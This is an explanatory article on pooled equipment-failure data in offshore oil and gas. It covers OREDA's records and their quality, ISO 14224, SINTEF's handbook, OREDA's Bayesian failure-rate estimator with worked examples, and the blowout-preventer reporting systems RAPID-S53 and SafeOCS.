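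Ottermo and colleagues made only modest use of OREDA's handbooks, relying on them for some subsea equipment and for help in estimating what share of failures are dangerous. SINTEF prefers its own data, but it had also helped compile the handbooks and knew them well.

The forum that helped pay for SINTEF's handbook is also more open than OREDA. In 2021 it included 11 oil and gas companies, along with control system makers and engineering consultants, and two Norwegian regulators were observers. The Norwegian arms of Shell and ConocoPhillips were members even though both companies had left OREDA, so their departure does not mean they had given up on shared failure data.

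## What OREDA records and how good the records are

OREDA's database has a separate record for each piece of equipment, each failure and each maintenance task. This design worked well enough to become the basis of an international standard. The entries are less dependable than the design, especially on which part of a machine was at fault and why it failed.

### One compressor in the database

Suppose a member company has a gas compressor driven by a gas turbine on an offshore platform. The company creates one inventory record for the compressor. According to OREDA, this record contains a technical description, including manufacturer details, and the machine's operating conditions.

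OREDA calls the whole machine an equipment unit. Each unit is divided into subunits, and each subunit into maintainable items, which are normally the smallest parts that a crew works on separately. *Reliability improvement of compressors based on asset fleet reliability data* (Schulze Spüntrup, Londoño and colleagues, 2018) lists six subunits for a compressor: the compressor itself, power transmission, control and monitoring, lubrication, the shaft seal system, and a miscellaneous group. The gearbox, for example, is a maintainable item in the power transmission subunit.

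OREDA treats the compressor and the turbine as separate equipment units and counts the coupling between them as part of the compressor. A broken coupling is therefore a compressor failure and a broken turbine blade is not, although either could stop the flow of gas.

Other databases may draw the boundary elsewhere. ISO 14224 treats the small solenoid valve that controls a shutdown valve as part of the shutdown valve, but SINTEF's handbook of safety equipment lists it separately. An engineer who takes the shutdown valve's failure rate from SINTEF and forgets to add the solenoid's will overestimate the valve's reliability.

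Now suppose that one of the compressor's shaft seals begins to leak gas. The company adds a failure record and links it to the inventory record. Selvik (2014), in *Collection and exchange of reliability and maintenance data for equipment*, listed the fields in the 2006 edition of ISO 14224 and marked the ones that every company had to fill in. The main entries for this leak might be:

| Field | Possible entry | Compulsory? |
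|---|---|---|
| Failure date | Day on which someone found the leak | Yes |
| Failure mode | External leakage of gas | Yes |
| Effect on the compressor | Degraded | Yes |
| Subunit | Shaft seal system | No |
| Maintainable item | Dry gas seal | No |
| Failure mechanism | Wear | No |
| Failure cause | Faulty installation | No |
| How staff found it | Inspection | No |
| Operating condition | Running | No |

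The optional fields contain most of what an engineer would need to prevent the next leak. A company could meet the standard's minimum by reporting that this compressor leaked on a certain day and how badly the leak affected it. (OREDA can ask its members for more, and its own description of a failure record includes the cause.)

Two careful people could assign even this simple leak to different subunits, because the list that Schulze Spüntrup and colleagues give has shaft seals under the compressor subunit and dry gas seals under the shaft seal system.

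People also confuse the failure mode with the mechanism and the cause. The mode is the observed effect, such as gas leaking out. The mechanism is the physical or chemical process behind it, and the cause lies in the item's design, manufacture, installation, use or maintenance. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, notes that some data sources wrongly list corrosion as a failure mode. Corrosion can make a valve leak or stick, so an analyst who finds only "corrosion" in the record can't tell whether the valve would have closed in an emergency.

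When the crew replaces the seal, the company adds a maintenance record and links it to the failure. A scheduled oil change isn't prompted by a failure, so the company links that record directly to the compressor's inventory record. At one count, OREDA covered 17,000 equipment units, with 39,000 failure records (a little over two per unit) and 73,000 maintenance records.

### What counts as a failure

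OREDA counts an item as failed when it loses its ability to perform a required function or when that ability deteriorates, so a compressor can fail without stopping. Eisinger and Clavé explained that the definition includes failures of safety, control or monitoring devices, as well as faults that staff discover during an inspection or test, if those faults need repair.

OREDA counts a shutdown as a failure only if there is a record of maintenance work. It does not count planned maintenance as a failure, even though this takes a compressor out of service. It also excludes shutdowns caused by external conditions and those after which nobody finds anything physically wrong.

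This rule keeps false alarms out of the failure rate, but it also makes the rate depend on whether crews request repairs. If a faulty sensor stops the compressor and an operator restarts it without requesting a repair, OREDA doesn't count a failure. On a platform where the crew opens a work order after every stop, a technician might find the fault, and OREDA would count the same event.

Each failure also has a severity class. A critical failure is an immediate and complete loss of function. A degraded failure impairs the function without ending it, and an incipient failure is a flaw that has no immediate effect but could get worse. Companies judge severity only by the effect on the equipment unit. A compressor that stops has failed critically even if a spare takes over and the platform loses no production. Engineers elsewhere can then use the failure rate for a platform with no spare, or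 work out how much a spare would help.

The choice of which severity classes to count can greatly change a failure rate. Langseth and Lindqvist (2004), in *Competing risks for repairable systems*, studied the OREDA history of the compressor subunit of one offshore compressor. Of its 86 events, 30 were critical, 30 were degraded, 25 were incipient and one had no severity class. Counting every event gives a rate almost three times as high as counting only the critical failures.

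Incipient failures made up 19 of the first 44 events and only 6 of the last 42. The dates and codes alone don't show whether the ageing machine had more serious faults or the crew had stopped reporting minor ones.

### How OREDA's guidelines became ISO 14224

The first edition of the standard, ISO's *Petroleum and natural gas industries* (1999), started "more or less" from OREDA's guidelines for data collection, as Clavé put it in his 2017 talk. ISO issued a second edition in 2006 and a third, *Petroleum, petrochemical and natural gas industries*, in 2016. ISO reviewed and confirmed the third edition in 2022, and it is still current.

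The standard gives companies a common vocabulary. It specifies failure modes for each class of equipment and lists failure mechanisms and causes that apply to all classes. It sets the minimum data that companies must collect and a format for exchanging them. It doesn't recommend failure rates, and apart from some basic principles, it leaves the methods of analysis to its users.

The standard's vocabulary grew from 51 definitions in the 2006 edition, by Selvik's count, to 98 in the final draft of the third edition, according to Selvik and Isaksen (2016) in *ISO 14224*. In *Addressing human error when collecting failure cause information*, Selvik and Bellamy (2020) reported that one addition was a definition of human error, which no other ISO standard had at the time, but they found that the standard still dealt mainly with equipment failures.

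The third edition also tries to discourage the popular term "mean time to repair", because engineers use it to mean different things. Some count only the hours a crew spends on the repair. Others add the wait for parts and people, and others also include the time before anyone noticed the fault.

Selvik and Ford (2017), in *Down Time Terms and Information Used for Assessment of Equipment Reliability*, showed how much the choice of when downtime starts can matter for subsurface valves that shut off a well. They used failure counts from Norwegian safety tests and assumed plausible repair times and a test every six months. When they counted downtime from the detection of a fault, the valves were available 99.99% of the time. When they also counted the time a valve was broken without anyone knowing, availability fell to 99.42%, which means more than fifty times as much downtime. A company can't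 work out that undetected period from the failure record, because the recorded failure date is the date of detection.

### What the quality checks can miss

After each member checks its own data, the project manager checks whether the data follow OREDA's guidelines. The database software also has quality checks. Checks like these should find empty fields and impossible codes, but they are much less likely to find a wrong code that looks plausible, and they can't find a failure that nobody reported.

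The clearest published figure on coding errors is thirty years old. According to Selvik and Ford, *Practical experience with a data collection project* (Sandtorv, Hokstad and Thompson, 1996) reported that OREDA's quality checks had found wrong interpretations or wrong codes in 39% of cases. ISO 14224 did not yet exist, and OREDA presumably corrected the errors it found, so the figure is better evidence that coding is difficult than that two-fifths of today's records are wrong. OREDA does not seem to have published a newer figure.

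Sandtorv and colleagues also found that people with the necessary knowledge weren't always available to collect the data, and that specifications for complex equipment were hard to agree on. The route a record takes helps explain both problems. A technician sees a leaking seal and writes a work order to get it fixed. Later, a data collector reads the order and chooses the codes, and later still an analyst decides what the codes mean. Selvik and Isaksen's diagram of the process shows this repeated interpretation between the event and the analysis.

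The data collector often arrives long after the repair. Selvik and Ford describe collectors who copy information out of one system, convert it and re-enter it in another. Some of what they need may be in a supplier's files. If the original report is incomplete and the people who did the work have forgotten the details, collectors have to estimate. This is why a record may give a round 24 hours for replacing a choke, the valve that regulates the flow from a well.

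Collecting subsea data by hand is slow, which can also bias the failure rate. Collectors concentrate on failures and may not record other maintenance. They then count some hours when the equipment was out of service as operating hours, which makes the calculated failure rate too low.

Test staff may also have a reason not to report a failure. Selvik and Ford give the example of a valve that is allowed to leak by no more than 2.0 bar but leaks by 2.1. Failing it means more paperwork and more frequent tests, so the staff might extend the test or adjust something until the valve passes, and anyone who checks the data later will see an ordinary successful test.

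Minor failures are probably the easiest to neglect, because each one needs its own analysis, which Total found hard to do. A company short of time can save a lot of work by leaving them out without affecting its critical failure rate.

Preventive maintenance can be poorly recorded too. Langseth, in *Analysis of survival times using Bayesian networks*, examined OREDA's gas turbine records from phase IV (1994–96) and found that very many of the entries on planned and actual maintenance were missing. Members need these entries to work out how often to service a turbine. One of Langseth's two statistical methods linked maintenance to how long the turbines ran before failing. The other, a standard regression, found no significant link, and he suspected the missing entries were one reason.

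### The part called "unknown"

Schulze Spüntrup and colleagues used OREDA's data on 22 turbine-driven compressors from eight offshore installations to find which compressor parts fail most often. The data listed more failures under "unknown" than under any named maintainable item.

The most common failure mode was an abnormal instrument reading, which made up more than 30% of all failures. Leaks of the gas being compressed accounted for another 6.25%. About a third of those leak records did not identify the part that had leaked. Schulze Spüntrup and colleagues argue that an investigation after the failure should have been able to identify the part, and they consider the missing information a serious safety problem.

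They also found combinations of codes that they considered illogical. In some records, the failure mode was an abnormal instrument reading but the item was unknown. They reasoned that anyone who knew a reading was abnormal must have known which instrument it came from.

An "unknown" in OREDA doesn't prove that nobody at the installation knew which part was faulty. The crew may have known, while the data collector had only a work order that said "fixed leak". In other cases, an operator in the control room may see an impossible temperature without knowing whether the sensor, the wiring or the monitoring unit is at fault, and a technician might replace two of them and never find out. Either way, the analyst can't tell from the record which part to improve.

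Schulze Spüntrup and colleagues also forecast that a compressor without any maintenance would still be 80% reliable after 2.56 years. That figure is best ignored because their printed formula doesn't match their assumption that a failure in any subsystem stops the whole compressor. The formula gives the chance that at least one part is still working. Their counts of "unknown" entries don't depend on it.

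Complaints about missing explanations for failures are much older. In *The basic concepts of failure analysis*, Rausand and Øien (1996) used a gate valve as an example to show how to interpret OREDA's terms, pointed out the database's limits and proposed improvements. According to Schulze Spüntrup and colleagues, one proposal was to record failure causes and mechanisms, which OREDA still did not collect in 2018.

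For each failure mode, OREDA's handbooks list failure mechanisms, which older editions called "failure descriptors". For the compressor that Langseth and Lindqvist studied, 81 of the 86 events had a mechanism code.

But companies often had no specific explanation to enter. In 64 of the 86 events, the code was general, such as "general mechanical failure", and only 17 had anything more specific. Langseth and Lindqvist also couldn't always tell which parts a repair had covered, so they analysed the subunit as a whole. Selvik in 2014, and Selvik and Isaksen in 2016, twenty years after Rausand and Øien's article, were still calling for better data on the mechanisms and causes of failures.

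### SINTEF's alternative: reading the work orders

SINTEF managed OREDA for seven phases, but it based its PDS handbook mainly on other data. PDS is a Norwegian acronym for the reliability of safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, controllers and valves that automatically shut equipment down when something goes wrong. The PDS forum helps pay for the handbook.

Ottermo and colleagues relied mainly on operational reviews, in which equipment experts from the operating company, often with a consultant, read the reports in the company's maintenance system and classify the failure each one describes. The data behind the 2021 edition cover more than 3 billion operating hours for topside equipment and more than 750 million for equipment under water or in wells.

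The reviewers sort failures by the effect they would have in an emergency. The most important class, "dangerous undetected", covers faults that would stop the equipment from protecting the plant and that automatic self-tests don't reveal, such as a shutdown valve that has stuck open unnoticed. A valve that closes without a command is a safe failure, because it shuts the plant down unnecessarily. OREDA's severity classes could label both failures critical, so an analyst has to use the failure mode to tell them apart.

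Ottermo and colleagues preferred the reviews because of this careful classification, the large amount of equipment covered and the fairly recent data, mostly from the previous 10 to 15 years. OREDA contributed to their figures for some subsea equipment and for the share of dangerous failures. It also helped them estimate how many hidden dangerous failures come from random hardware faults rather than systematic causes.

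SINTEF also made only limited use of the figures that Norway's petroleum regulator collects. These cover many more facilities but come mainly from scheduled tests, so they usually miss failures found between tests. The resulting failure rates may be too low for valves and fire doors, whose faults are often discovered in ordinary use.

For example, reviewers found 248 dangerous undetected failures among 1,846 topside shutdown valves, in 92 million hours of service at ten facilities. They counted a valve as failed if it did not close, leaked too much when closed, or took longer to close than the plant allowed. SINTEF estimates that slow closing makes up 40% of the dangerous failures, so the failure rate for the same valves would be much lower if slow closing were not counted.

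SINTEF then gave a quarter of the normal weight to failures from facilities that had reported unusually many, typically because one fault kept recurring or because the classification was doubtful. This reduced the count to 215 and the rate from 2.7 to 2.3 failures per million hours. Readers may object that a recurring fault would still leave a valve open in an emergency, but they can use the unadjusted count, which SINTEF also prints.

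The rate in the previous edition, from 2013, was only 1.9. It rested mainly on reviews at two facilities and on OREDA data from 1997 to 2003, and Ottermo and colleagues attribute the increase to the facilities they have added since. One facility in the new edition had 1.1 failures per million hours and another had 5.2, with more than twenty failures at each. The average therefore depends heavily on which facilities take part, and the increase doesn't prove that OREDA had missed failures.

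Even after reading the work orders, SINTEF knew the size of only about 55% of the valves and the design of about 75%. It therefore relied partly on expert judgement to give separate failure rates for large and small valves.

Equinor belongs to both OREDA and the PDS forum, and it recommends SINTEF's figures for its safety calculations. In *New handbook*, Hauge (2021) quotes Mathilde Cot, a safety specialist at Equinor, who considers the figures realistic and representative of the company's installations. Hauge helped write the handbook and was promoting it. Equinor had also supplied a large amount of the data, so the figures ought to resemble its own experience.

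SINTEF's reviews are almost entirely Norwegian, so a company in Angola or the Gulf of Mexico has less reason to expect them to match its own equipment. OREDA has data from both regions. It also covers much more than safety equipment. The PDS handbook has no entry for gas compressors, for example, so an engineer who wants their failure rates would still need OREDA or a similar source.

The PDS forum is now trying to reduce the copying of data between systems. *APOS 2.0* (Lundteigen and Håbrekke, 2026) describes a pilot in which operators send SINTEF machine-readable failure data on shutdown valves and one type of gas detector. SINTEF's scripts read the files, add up the dangerous undetected failures and fill in a new data sheet for the handbook. This should prevent mistakes in re-entering data, but someone at the operating company still has to decide which failures were dangerous.

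## How pooled OREDA records become failure rates

OREDA's handbooks turn failure counts from many installations into an average failure rate and a range showing how much the rate varies between installations. Dividing total failures by total hours often gives nearly the same average, but it leaves out this variation, which is what an engineer predicting failures at a new site most needs to know.

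### Why one overall rate misleads

Suppose three platforms use the same type of pump. Platform A had 2 failures in 2 million hours, platform B had 10 in 2 million, and platform C had 8 in 4 million. Their rates are 1, 5 and 2 failures per million hours. Together they had 20 failures in 8 million hours, or 2.5 per million hours.

If all the pumps had the same underlying failure rate, its 90% confidence interval would run from 1.7 to 3.6 failures per million hours. The rates at A and B are both outside that interval. An engineer designing a fourth platform might cautiously plan for a rate of 3.6 and still have far too few spare parts if its pumps failed as often as B's.

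Collecting more data this way makes the problem worse. If the platforms ran ten times as long and kept failing at the same rates, the interval would shrink to between 2.2 and 2.8 and exclude all three platforms' rates. The interval only measures how precisely the engineer knows the average.

In *PIPELINE FAILURE RATES-1* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006), Caleyo, Alfonso and colleagues criticised pipeline analysts for adding kilometres of pipe to their data to reduce statistical uncertainty while ignoring the error that comes from merging unlike systems. They warned that this could lead operators to set the wrong maintenance priorities, and recommended testing whether the systems could plausibly have equal failure rates before merging their data. For the three platforms, one of the methods they describe, a likelihood ratio test, gives about a 4% chance of differences this large if the true rates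 were equal. An analyst using the usual 5% threshold would therefore not merge the platforms' data.

But then each platform would have only its own data. OREDA's method uses all the data and estimates how much the platforms differ.

### The estimator step by step

Cunha's 2025 Brazilian doctoral thesis, *A Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Failure Count Data*, describes the procedure in the 2015 OREDA handbook. The procedure assumes that each group of equipment, here each platform, has its own constant failure rate, and that these rates vary around a common average. The analyst needs only the number of failures n and the hours in service τ for each of the k platforms. In this table, τ is in millions of hours.

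| Quantity | Formula | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Initial average, θ₁ | Σn / Στ | 20 / 8 = 2.5 |
| Total hours, S₁ | Στ | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 |
| Sum of squared hours, S₂ | Στ² | 4 + 4 + 16 = 24 |
| Scatter, V | Σ(n − θ₁τ)² / τ | 4.5 + 12.5 + 1 = 18 |
| Variance between platforms, σ² | S₁(V − (k − 1)θ₁) / (S₁² − S₂) | 8 × 13 / 40 = 2.6 |
| Weight of each platform, w | 1 / (θ₁/τ + σ²) | 0.26, 0.26 and 0.31 |
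| Final average | Σ(w × n/τ) / Σw | 2.63 |

The scatter V compares each platform's failures with the number expected at the average rate. At 2.5 failures per million hours, A and B would each have had 5 failures and C 10. Even if the pumps were identical, chance would produce a scatter of about (k − 1)θ₁, or 5. The actual scatter is 18, which is 13 more than expected by chance. The rest of the formula for σ² converts this excess into a variance between platforms. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.6 failures per million hours.

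Calculating the variance of the three observed rates directly is simpler but gives 4.3, which is too high because it includes scatter due to chance.

The weights account for both kinds of variation. Platform C has twice as many hours as A, so simple pooling gives it twice the weight. OREDA's method gives it only about 1.2 times the weight, because the extra hours make the estimate for C more precise but add little information about other platforms. If σ² were zero, the weights would be proportional to the hours and the final average would equal the simple one.

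In this example the average rises only from 2.5 to 2.6, but the range changes much more. The analyst fits a gamma distribution with the same average and variance, and 90% of it lies between 0.6 and 5.7 failures per million hours, a range that includes the rates of all three platforms.

| Method | Average (failures per million hours) | 90% range | What the range describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | 2.5 | 1.7 to 3.6 | Uncertainty about one shared rate |
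| OREDA's estimator | 2.6 | 0.6 to 5.7 | Variation in the rate from platform to platform |

Sometimes platforms differ less than they would by chance alone, and the formula gives a negative variance, which is impossible. Treating the variance as zero would leave no spread for fitting a gamma distribution. According to Cunha, OREDA instead uses the ordinary variance of the observed rates, while ISO 14224 has a different rule.

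OREDA's rule can make the analyst overconfident. Suppose A, B and C had 4, 6 and 10 failures in the same hours as before. The formula would give a negative variance, so the rule would use the ordinary variance, 0.25. The fitted gamma distribution would then carry as much weight as 25 failures in 10 million hours, although the platforms had only 20 failures in 8 million hours.

The estimate of σ² is also unreliable when there are few platforms. In the original example it depends entirely on B, because the formula gives a negative variance for A and C alone. The range of 0.6 to 5.7 treats the estimated average and variance as exact, so a range that included their uncertainty would be even wider. The method's main attraction is that it is easy to calculate. Cunha notes that it needs no optimisation software and gives this as the reason OREDA adopted it.

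### Using the pool at a new site

The gamma distribution can serve as the prior for a platform that was not in the pool. Vatn (2021), in the reliability lecture summary *TPK4120*, interprets its two parameters as a number of failures and a time in service. The time is the average failure rate divided by the variance, 2.63 / 2.6, or about 1.01 million hours. The number of failures is that time multiplied by the average failure rate, or about 2.65.

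The pool therefore counts as only 2.65 failures in about a million hours, although it contains 20 failures in 8 million hours. The estimated variance between platforms determines how much weight the pool gets.

Suppose platform D runs its pumps for a million hours without a failure. The analyst adds D's record to the prior and gets 2.65 failures in 2.01 million hours, or 1.3 per million hours. Using the simply pooled data as the prior would have given 20 failures in 9 million hours, or 2.2 per million hours.

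If D instead starts badly, with 5 failures in its first million hours, OREDA's prior would give an estimate of 3.8 failures per million hours and the simply pooled prior would give 2.8. In both cases, the simply pooled prior makes the analyst too slow to notice that D is unusual, unless all the platforms have the same rate.

New data change a prior less when its spread is narrower. Vatn's example is a gas detector on an offshore platform, with a prior average of 0.7 failures per million hours and a standard deviation of 0.3. That prior carries the same weight as 5.4 failures in 7.8 million hours. One failure in 60 detector-years raises the estimate only to 0.78, although the rate from those 60 years alone would be 1.9. Vatn points out that the prior can come from experts as well as from data on similar equipment, so a confident expert can influence the result as much as a large database.

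### Why a pool can hide names but must keep groups

This calculation requires separate failure counts and hours for each platform, but not the platforms' names. An analyst can't calculate V from industry totals, whether for pumps or for AI systems.

The groups also have to be small enough to show differences between platforms. Suppose one company owned both A and B and reported them together as 12 failures in 4 million hours. The pool would contain two groups, with rates of 3 and 2 per million hours. The formula would give a negative variance, and OREDA's fallback would give a variance of 0.5 instead of 2.6. The 90% range would narrow to 1.5–3.8, well below platform B's rate of 5. Combining the platforms would hide the company's worst one, even though the company had reported its failures accurately.

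Smaller groups make it easier for members to guess whose records they are looking at. To keep the groups private, the project manager can run the calculation and publish only the average and standard deviation. Readers can work out the gamma prior from those, but they can't check the grouping or repeat the calculation for a narrower class of pumps.

Langseth and Lindqvist had to protect their OREDA data differently, so they multiplied all the failure times for their compressor by an undisclosed number. Other researchers can still see the order of the failures and whether they became more frequent, which is enough to study maintenance patterns. But they can't calculate the number of failures per year, so the data aren't useful to an engineer who needs a failure rate.

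### A falling failure rate that no aircraft had

Mixing unlike equipment can also create a trend that none of the equipment has. The classic example comes from *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000), a reprint of a 1963 paper on air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet aircraft. In the pooled data, the failure rate seemed to fall the longer a system had run since its last failure, which is odd for machinery that wears out.

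*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) describes Proschan's analysis of failure data from 17 systems on Boeing 720s. When Proschan tested each aircraft separately and combined the results, he found no significant trend. When he pooled the times between failures, he found a declining failure rate, a result that would have had a probability of only 0.007 if all the aircraft had shared the same constant rate. He concluded that each aircraft had its own constant rate and that pooling these different rates had produced the decline.

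Suppose half of a group of pumps have a constant rate of 1 failure per million hours and the other half have a constant rate of 5. At the start, the average rate is 3. After half a million hours, most of the bad pumps have failed at least once, so the pumps that have never failed are mostly good ones, and their average rate is about 1.5. After a million hours it is about 1.1. An engineer who saw only the pooled data might put off maintenance, thinking the pumps had improved, even though each pump's rate has stayed the same.

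Lindqvist reports a later analysis of the same aircraft, which confirmed Proschan's point that the pooled data mixed different failure rates, typically about a third above or below the average. It also found a slight upward trend over time (p = 0.022). According to the fitted model, the failure rate rose by about 12% with each doubling of time in service. The systems may therefore have been slowly wearing out, the opposite of what the pooled data suggested.

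OREDA's estimator avoids Proschan's problem because it lets each group have its own rate. It would have missed the upward trend because it uses only the total number of failures in each group, not their dates.

### The constant-rate assumption

The estimator assumes that the failure rate within each group is constant, so it treats a twenty-year-old pump as no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Cunha explains that this assumption is popular because it keeps the mathematics simple, and that ISO 14224 also recommends it. It lets an analyst update the prior just by adding failures and hours. People still use the approach well outside the oil industry. *A reliability data aggregation method for fusion-oriented research facilities* (2026) used a constant rate and a gamma distribution to combine mixed and incomplete data sources.

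Cunha considers the assumption too restrictive for offshore equipment, which has to withstand heat, pressure, vibration and corrosive fluids. The thesis replaces it with a Weibull model, in which one extra parameter allows the failure rate to rise, fall or stay constant. The model assumes that a repair fixes the immediate fault and leaves the rest of the machine as worn as before, which is plausible offshore because major repairs there are slow and expensive. With this model, the analyst can no longer update the prior by simple addition and has to use computer simulation. Cunha tested the model on simulated data, applied it to OREDA's data on booster pumps, and built it into a web application for other analysts.

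A constant rate seems to describe fairly well how often the compressor that Langseth and Lindqvist studied failed critically over the long run, but not how often the crew recorded a fault of any kind. Of its 86 failures of all severities, 56 happened in the first half of the period and 30 in the second. If the rate were constant and failures were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Thirty of the 86 were critical, and these were split evenly, with 15 in each half.

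Even the critical failures were not independent, although the estimator assumes they are. Five of them happened within 11 of the 1,659 time units covered by the data, when a constant rate would produce about 0.2 failures in that time. The crew may have made several attempts to fix the same fault. The estimator would count five separate failures, so one persistent fault might make this platform look much worse than others.

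Conditions can also change from year to year for reasons unrelated to the equipment's age. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) forecast failures of different hard drive models using a gamma prior and allowed for the drives' age, but its forecast intervals were "far too narrow" because the method left out year-to-year changes. OREDA's records cover far fewer machines over many years, so its users are less likely to notice such changes.

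Cunha notes that analysts can calculate OREDA's failure rates from either calendar time or operating time. For a standby pump that runs a tenth of the time, the rate per operating hour is ten times the rate per calendar hour. Both rates are valid, but an engineer who applies one to the wrong kind of hours will be off by a factor of ten.

### Repairs that hide critical failures

The critical failure rate also depends on how well maintenance crews catch problems early. If a crew repairs a compressor that has begun to perform badly, the problem is recorded as a degraded failure, and the repair may prevent a critical failure that would otherwise have been recorded later. Langseth, Haugen and Sandtorv (1998), in *Analysis of OREDA data for maintenance optimisation*, estimated the rate of critical failures when degraded failures are also present, in order to predict how maintenance would change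 that rate. They used OREDA data as an example.

Suppose a type of pump develops 10 faults per million hours, all of which would become critical if nobody intervened. A crew that catches 6 of them will record 4 critical failures, and a crew that catches 2 will record 8. The pumps are equally good, but one platform's critical failure rate is twice the other's. An analyst who applies the well-staffed platform's rate of 4 to an unmanned platform could underestimate the true rate there, which could be as high as 10.

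Langseth and Lindqvist tried to separate the condition of the equipment from the quality of the maintenance. Their model includes the probability that the crew prevents a critical failure by intervening early, and the probability that such a repair leaves the equipment as good as new. They suggested companies could compare these probabilities between plants to find where maintenance needed to improve.

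The failure records can't show whether such a model is right. Langseth and Lindqvist point out that a model in which degraded and critical failures are independent could explain any data set of this kind equally well. They rejected that model for engineering reasons, since a degraded failure is by definition a step towards a critical one. They also cite Bunea and Bedford's finding that choosing the wrong model can substantially affect maintenance plans.

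The compressor had 30 critical failures and 55 degraded or incipient failures that were repaired early. If none of those 55 would have become critical, the early repairs prevented no critical failures, but if all of them would have, the compressor might have had 85 critical failures without the repairs. The handbook's critical failure rates therefore apply to equipment maintained about as well as the equipment in the pool, and some of the variance that OREDA's estimator finds between platforms may come from differences in their crews rather than their machines.

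## Blowout preventers: an industry database and a government one

Two databases collect offshore drilling companies' reports of failures in blowout preventers, the devices that seal an oil or gas well when it gets out of control. RAPID-S53 is a joint industry project that relies on a contract between its members, as OREDA does. SafeOCS is a US government programme, and a federal law keeps its reports confidential. Both began collecting these reports in 2016.

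### The equipment and the disaster

A blowout preventer (BOP) is a stack of large valves on top of a well. Drillers normally hold back oil and gas with the weight of the fluid in the hole. If that isn't enough, the crew closes the preventer. It has a rubber ring that squeezes tight around the drill pipe, and pairs of steel blocks called rams. Some rams close around the pipe, while others cut through it and seal the hole. In deep water the stack stands on the seabed, and the crew operates it from the rig through two control pods, so that one can take over if the other fails.

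The stack and its controls have thousands of parts, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' 2023 SafeOCS annual report, *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety*. The equipment is on standby most of the time, so crews have to test it regularly to find out whether it would work. If an important part fails on the seabed, the crew may have to haul the whole stack up to the rig. The industry calls this a stack pull, and it can take days.

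On 20 April 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven people died. The blowout preventer did not seal the well, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP's investigators found a faulty solenoid valve in one of the preventer's control pods and weak batteries in the other.

Three companies each had part of the relevant history. BP, which was in charge of the well, knew about failures on its own wells. Transocean, which owned the rig and its preventer, knew about failures in its own fleet. Cameron, which had built the preventer, knew about the failures its customers had told it about. All three later joined RAPID-S53.

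### RAPID-S53

The name stands for Reliability and Performance Information Database, and S53 is the American Petroleum Institute's standard for this equipment. Seven drilling contractors built the original database. They had good reason to, because they own and maintain the preventers on the rigs that oil companies hire. The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP) was collecting similar data separately. In February 2015 it sent its members a prospectus for a joint project, according to ISHN's *Oil & gas industry launches blowout preventer reliability Joint Industry Project* (2016). The International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC) coordinates the project.

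The project started with 20 companies: the seven contractors, ten oil companies and the three main manufacturers of preventers. A BP adviser estimated that the contractors carried out about 60% of the world's deepwater drilling with subsea preventers (Ainsworth, 2016, in IADC's magazine). By December 2022 the project had 26 members, according to *Well Control System Performance Improvement through Data Sharing* (Kucharski, 2022). They included three component makers, as well as Shell and ExxonMobil, which had both left OREDA. Even a very large oil company hires a limited number of deepwater rigs, so it may gain more from pooling data on preventers than on pumps.

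Every company has a seat on the board. According to Drilling Contractor's *Joint Industry Project formed to establish BOP Reliability Database*, the first board elected an Oversight Committee with four contractors, three oil companies and all three manufacturers to run the project from day to day. Unlike in OREDA, the manufacturers therefore help run a database of their own products' faults. This might make them defensive, but it also means that the people who can change the designs learn about the failures.

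A member that has a failure or finds a defect enters what it knows, including the component and the suspected cause. It can correct the entry later, often after a formal root cause analysis. Other members can sort the records by system, component or region at any time. The database held more than 7,900 reports by August 2019, according to Drilling Contractor's *Rapid-S53 advances well control equipment design, manufacturing, operation and maintenance* (2019).

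Members also record which equipment each rig has and how much it was used, so they can compare the number of failures of a component with the number in service over the same period. Kucharski, the project's manager, said its designers had benchmarked the database against ISO 14224. They intended it for "fire-fighters" at the "coal face", meaning engineers with a problem to fix now. OREDA's users more often want a failure rate for a design or a risk analysis.

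Members found early on that leaks of hydraulic fluid from hoses, tubing and fittings were among the five most common kinds of defect. IOGP paid for members to analyse the leaks, and they wrote informal guidelines for preventing them. The BP adviser told Ainsworth that the number of unscheduled retrievals to repair these parts then showed a "200% improvement". A count can't fall by more than 100%, so the size of the improvement is unclear, and a single period is too short to rule out luck. But the members had found a shared problem and agreed on a remedy within months.

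### What US operators must report

SafeOCS began as a voluntary programme for reporting near misses. In August 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the offshore safety regulator, agreed that the Bureau of Transportation Statistics would develop it. SafeOCS's stated reason for a public pool is that companies don't usually share safety data across the industry, and data collected by industry groups often stay with their members.

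The Well Control Rule, which BSEE published in April 2016 after the Deepwater Horizon investigations, made failure reports compulsory. In October 2016, BSEE expanded SafeOCS to receive them, according to Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*. The operator, the oil company in charge of the well, must submit the reports. An earlier version of the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, also required the operator to notify the manufacturer within 30 days of identifying a failure.

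The government has repeatedly changed its position on who else should get the report. Under the 2019 version of the rule, operators did not have to notify BSEE if it had named a third party to receive the reports, and it had named the statistics bureau. The 2023 version required operators to report to both. In February 2026 BSEE proposed ending this double reporting (Federal Register 2026). It also proposed giving operators 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failure.

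BSEE estimated that these changes and another cut in paperwork would save the industry about $434,000 over ten years, or roughly $43,000 a year, which hardly matters to companies that drill in deep water. Confidentiality is a better reason to drop the second copy, because the law that protects reports to the statistics bureau does not cover reports sent directly to BSEE. The government amended this section of the regulations again around the start of August 2026, according to the eCFR's *What are the general requirements for BOP systems and system components?*, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply.

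According to PolicyRisk's *Offshore Oil Barriers Get Reporting Renewal* (2026), members of RAPID-S53 can let the project send their failure data to the statistics bureau through a direct link between the two systems, so they don't have to enter it twice.

### How the confidentiality law works

Congress passed the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) in 2002 and renewed it in 2018. It covers information that a federal statistical agency collects under a promise of confidentiality. The agency may use the information only for statistics. Unless a company consents, nobody may use its identifiable data to regulate it, prosecute it or decide a case against it. An official who wilfully discloses such data faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

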